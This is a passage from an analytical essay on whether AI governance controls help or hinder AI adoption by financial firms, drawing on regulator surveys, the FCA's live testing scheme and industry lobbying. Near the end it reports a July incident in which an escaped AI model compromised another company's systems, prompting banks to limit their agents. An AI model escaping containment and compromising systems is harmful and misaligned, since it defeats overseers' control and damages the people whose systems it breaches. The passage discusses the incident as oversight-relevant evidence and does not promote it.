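Respondents most often named the availability and quality of data as a barrier, cited by 40% of industry respondents. The figure was 49% among traditional institutions and 34% among fintechs. If data is the main obstacle, improving off switches will not remove it, but better records might, to the extent that documenting data for oversight also makes it easier to use.

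The survey also found that 62% of firms that spend more than $100,000 a year on AI and have reached an advanced stage reported higher profits, compared with 39% of lower-spending organisations. Neither spending nor maturity measures how well a firm controls its systems. Profitable firms also have more to spend, so profit may partly explain the spending.

About 55% of industry respondents, and 76% of large institutions, found it hard to measure the value of AI. Most large banks would therefore be guessing at a figure like the dispute agent's £1 million, and couldn't do the calculation above with much precision. A firm that doesn't know whether its agent earns £1 million or £300,000 can't tell whether spending £300,000 on controls would leave most of those earnings or none.

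The Bank of England found that 58% of surveyed UK financial firms used AI in 2022 and 75% in 2024. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a share of 86% in 2026. The model risk expectations in SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, at least didn't prevent this growth. However, adoption was already rising before SS1/23 applied, and it also rose in countries that had nothing like it.

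The headline of Jakubowski's article suggests that autonomous trading remains limited. Trading has had hard limits and kill switches for years, which suggests that good controls alone are not enough to make firms bold. A trading error can cost $460 million in a single morning, and that risk may explain firms' caution better than any shortage of controls.

The mix of systems has changed as well. Wraight reports that about 7% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey were of high materiality, down from 16% in 2024, although their number rose. The total must therefore have more than doubled, and most of the additions were of lower materiality. These figures don't show whether controls sped up or slowed down adoption. Tiered review may have let simple uses through quickly, heavy review may be holding back the uses that matter most, or AI assistants may simply have become cheap and spread to every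 department.

Forty percent of respondents called information security and operational resilience a major constraint on buying AI from outside, more than for any other constraint. This is better evidence that improving controls speeds up adoption, since these firms say they buy less because they worry they can't secure the AI or keep it running. The evidence would be stronger if some of them had bought more after improving their controls.

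All these percentages depend heavily on who answers. Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, encouraged firms to complete the Bank and FCA's survey before it closed on 31 July, but firms with no AI to report had little reason to respond. The UK government's survey, which covered a broader sector with many more small businesses, put adoption at 21% among financial and real estate firms in early 2025, a few months after the regulators' 75%. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports a figure of 99% for British financial firms, from a study by Finastra, which sells software to them.

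### Why a correlation would not settle it

Even if a survey found that firms with strong AI governance use more AI, this would not show that governance speeds up adoption, because the same pattern could easily arise if governance had no effect on adoption.

Firms with a governance programme can be more likely to use agents even if the programme has no effect on adoption. In a hypothetical group of 100 large firms and 100 small ones, 90% of the large firms use agents because they have more money and specialists, while only 30% of the small firms do. These rates are the same with or without a programme. If 80 of the large firms and 20 of the small ones have a programme, 78 of the 100 firms with a programme use agents (72 large and 6 small), compared with 42 of the 100 without one (18 large and 24 small).

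Real firms differ in such ways. The UK government reports that across the economy larger firms adopted AI at more than double the rate of smaller ones. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that younger and more productive firms use AI more. Productive firms are probably also good at keeping records.

Adoption can also lead firms to add controls. In the Bank and FCA's survey, the ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of the total, while almost half of respondents had ten systems or fewer. A bank with hundreds of systems needs an inventory and a team of validators, unlike a firm with three, so the bank would have more governance because it had already adopted more AI.

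Outside finance, adoption has grown quickly with few controls. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based partly on 3,503 telephone interviews with British businesses of at least five employees. Saxton (2026), in *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't*, reports its finding that use rose from 16% to 32% in a year, while in-depth interviews found responsible use "typically informal and evolving". The share of users who check AI's outputs fell from 84% to 81%, which could be chance. Businesses evidently don't need formal governance to start using AI. But most of them aren't using it for tasks like paying refunds to strangers, and these findings don't show how much they would have adopted with better controls.

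Adopting AI may have little effect on a firm. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. If controls helped a bank run two working agents instead of ten faulty ones, measuring adoption by the number of systems would make it look slower.

A large bank could get much better evidence on whether shared controls speed up or slow down adoption by introducing them one department at a time, in random order. It would record how long each proposal takes to reach live use and how many systems are still running a year later. Departments still waiting for the controls would serve as the comparison group. It is hard to find a firm that has published even its approval times before and after introducing such controls.

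### AI Live Testing

The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme is the nearest thing to a trial of the idea. Firms test their AI with real customers, or prepare to, with advice from FCA specialists and technical help from Advai. The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms, with the first starting in October 2025.

Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* lists seven participants in the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Many of their projects involve ordinary customers, including tools that help people resolve debts, advise them on money or handle their complaints. The scheme covers how firms govern the systems and how they evaluate and monitor them in live use, which are much the same controls as the invented bank's.

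Firms liked the FCA's proposal for AI live testing. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* reports that respondents hoped it would help them find risks earlier, explain their models better and build trust. They also worried about data quality, the opacity of vendors' models and the complexity of running AI in daily operations, none of which a testing scheme removes.

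The scheme has no measured results yet, and the FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Its October 2026 paper on good and poor practice draws partly on the scheme, but a collection of examples can't establish whether participants launched sooner or had fewer faults than they would have without it. The FCA (2026) reported that applications to its Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, two older schemes for firms with new ideas, rose 49% in a year. Firms clearly want to talk to their regulator before they launch. That could be because the talks speed them up, or because the rules are hard to follow without them.

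Even the evaluation may provide little evidence of the scheme's effect. Fewer than 20 firms were due to take part, all of them volunteers and several among Britain's best-resourced banks, so if they do well, nobody will know whether the scheme was the reason. The FCA could provide better evidence by comparing them with applicants it turned away, and by reporting projects that participants abandoned as well as those they launched.

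### The case that controls slow adoption

Critics can point to delays that have already happened, while the gains from controls are mostly predictions. Validators have queues, and roundtable participants expected their usual methods to become unsustainable as generative AI and agents spread. Each new agent also requires paperwork. At the invented bank, a single project might need a model validation report, a data protection assessment, a vendor review, a security review and an entry in the AI inventory. If each takes two weeks and the teams work one after another, the project waits ten weeks, with much of that time spent describing the same agent five times.

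In July, the Global Financial Markets Association wrote to the FSB at length about the draft sound practices (GFMA, 2026). The association brings together trade associations for large financial firms in Europe, Asia and the United States. It generally supported the draft, but its main fear was that supervisors would turn the FSB's examples into requirements.

The FSB describes a large bank that keeps its AI inventory in dedicated software. An examiner who has read this might ask a small insurer why it uses a spreadsheet, and the insurer could buy the software because that is easier than arguing, even though no rule has changed. Something similar happened to American banks with SR 11-7, when the OCC had to tell small banks that annual validation had never been compulsory. In Britain, Latham & Watkins is already advising firms to map their AI uses against the FCA's October examples and have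 evidence ready, although the FCA's paper creates no new duties.

GFMA also objected to duplication, and wanted the FSB to make clear that firms can rely on their existing risk frameworks rather than build a parallel one for AI. For low-risk uses, it thought the business could sometimes do the testing without the second line, and that automated checks could replace manual reviews that add nothing. It also argued that using AI in an existing process shouldn't automatically count as making that process riskier. This is reasonable for a tool that drafts meeting notes, but less so for the dispute agent, which can repeat one mistake 75 times in a morning, far more than a single clerk could.

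GFMA also complained that major AI providers often have their own guardrails, audit logs and control interfaces, which don't work with anyone else's. A bank with three vendors may have to build its security and monitoring three times, which weakens the argument that a firm can build controls once and reuse them. The bank may then stay with one vendor to save money, and become more dependent on it. GFMA doubted that firms could always fix this by contract, because they may lack the bargaining power.

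The association represents firms that would have to pay for the controls, so it unsurprisingly prefers lighter ones. But it also asked the FSB to say more about governing agents after launch, including "continuous runtime monitoring and observability of AI system behavior", because approval before launch is not enough for systems that can change afterwards. It also wanted supervisors to judge human oversight by whether it works rather than whether a review step exists on paper.

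The industry objects mostly to paperwork before launch, and much less to monitoring and stopping systems in use. A form that takes ten weeks delays every project, including the many that would never have gone wrong, while an alert delays only those that do. Moving effort from forms to alerts would probably speed up adoption at most firms, but the first customers would carry more of the risk, because an alert comes after the system has wrongly refused someone. Banks still need slow checks before launch for decisions that are hard to reverse.

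Small firms have the most reason to complain about the cost of controls. A bank with 100 disputes a day has a hundredth of the invented bank's volume, so a similar agent might be worth £10,000 a year to it. Even the basic £50,000 package of controls would cost five times that. The bank can adopt the agent only if a vendor spreads the cost of controls over many customers, or if it goes without them.

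The Cambridge survey found that 47% of fintechs were at an advanced stage of adoption, against 30% of traditional institutions. Fintechs are often small, and many lack the layers of committees of a large bank, which supports the view that heavy governance slows firms down. But they also have fewer old computer systems and fewer problems with data, which could also explain their lead. The same survey found that 60% of traditional institutions were worried about losing human oversight, so their caution may be a choice as well as a result of procedure.

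### Looser American guidance and the July incident

In April 2026, unenforceable guidance that excludes AI agents replaced SR 11-7 for American banks. By November, several large and mid-sized banks were tightening the limits on their own agents, although no new rule required them to. This suggests that compliance was not the main thing slowing adoption, since the change in guidance should otherwise have made agents spread faster.

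Several banks set up internal teams to examine their systems in response to the July incidents at technology companies, in which an escaped OpenAI model compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. One source told Reuters that the incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. Banks were also preparing backup plans in case they had to shut an agent down, according to one source.

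People who think controls speed up adoption can cite this as their best recent example. The harm was real, and banks became more cautious within months because technology companies had failed to contain their models. Had those safeguards worked, the banks would presumably have continued adopting AI. On this view, banks need the backup plans before they can resume adoption.

People who think controls slow adoption can cite the same report, because the banks' caution took the form of controls, and an agent with access to fewer systems does less work. No bank in the report had suffered a loss from its own agents. Some banks may have overreacted to a dramatic story about experimental models they didn't use.

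The first reading seems somewhat better, because the fear came before the limits and would probably have slowed adoption without them. The failure happened at technology companies, so no bank could have prevented it with its own off switch. A careless firm elsewhere can make managers at a careful bank lose confidence in AI, and a bank whose controls help protect the industry's reputation gets only part of the benefit. This is another reason why firms left to themselves may spend too little on controls.

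All of this relies heavily on one unnamed source. Other signs of caution predate the incident. Davidson (2026), in *BoE Finds More Finance Firms Challenged By AI*, reported on 1 April that many more firms in a Bank of England survey were naming AI as the risk they found hardest to manage. The main adoption surveys were conducted too early to measure any slowdown the incident may have caused. The Cambridge fieldwork ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Digital Today, and the British survey closed on 31 July.

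The American change is no better a test of how looser rules affect adoption. The new guidance came only three months before the incident, which is less time than many banks need to approve one agent, and in November the OCC gave its examiners a new framework for AI. Comparing banks would be more useful. Those whose agents already had narrow credentials and a rehearsed fallback in July had less to change, so if controls protect adoption, these banks should have paused for less time than the rest.
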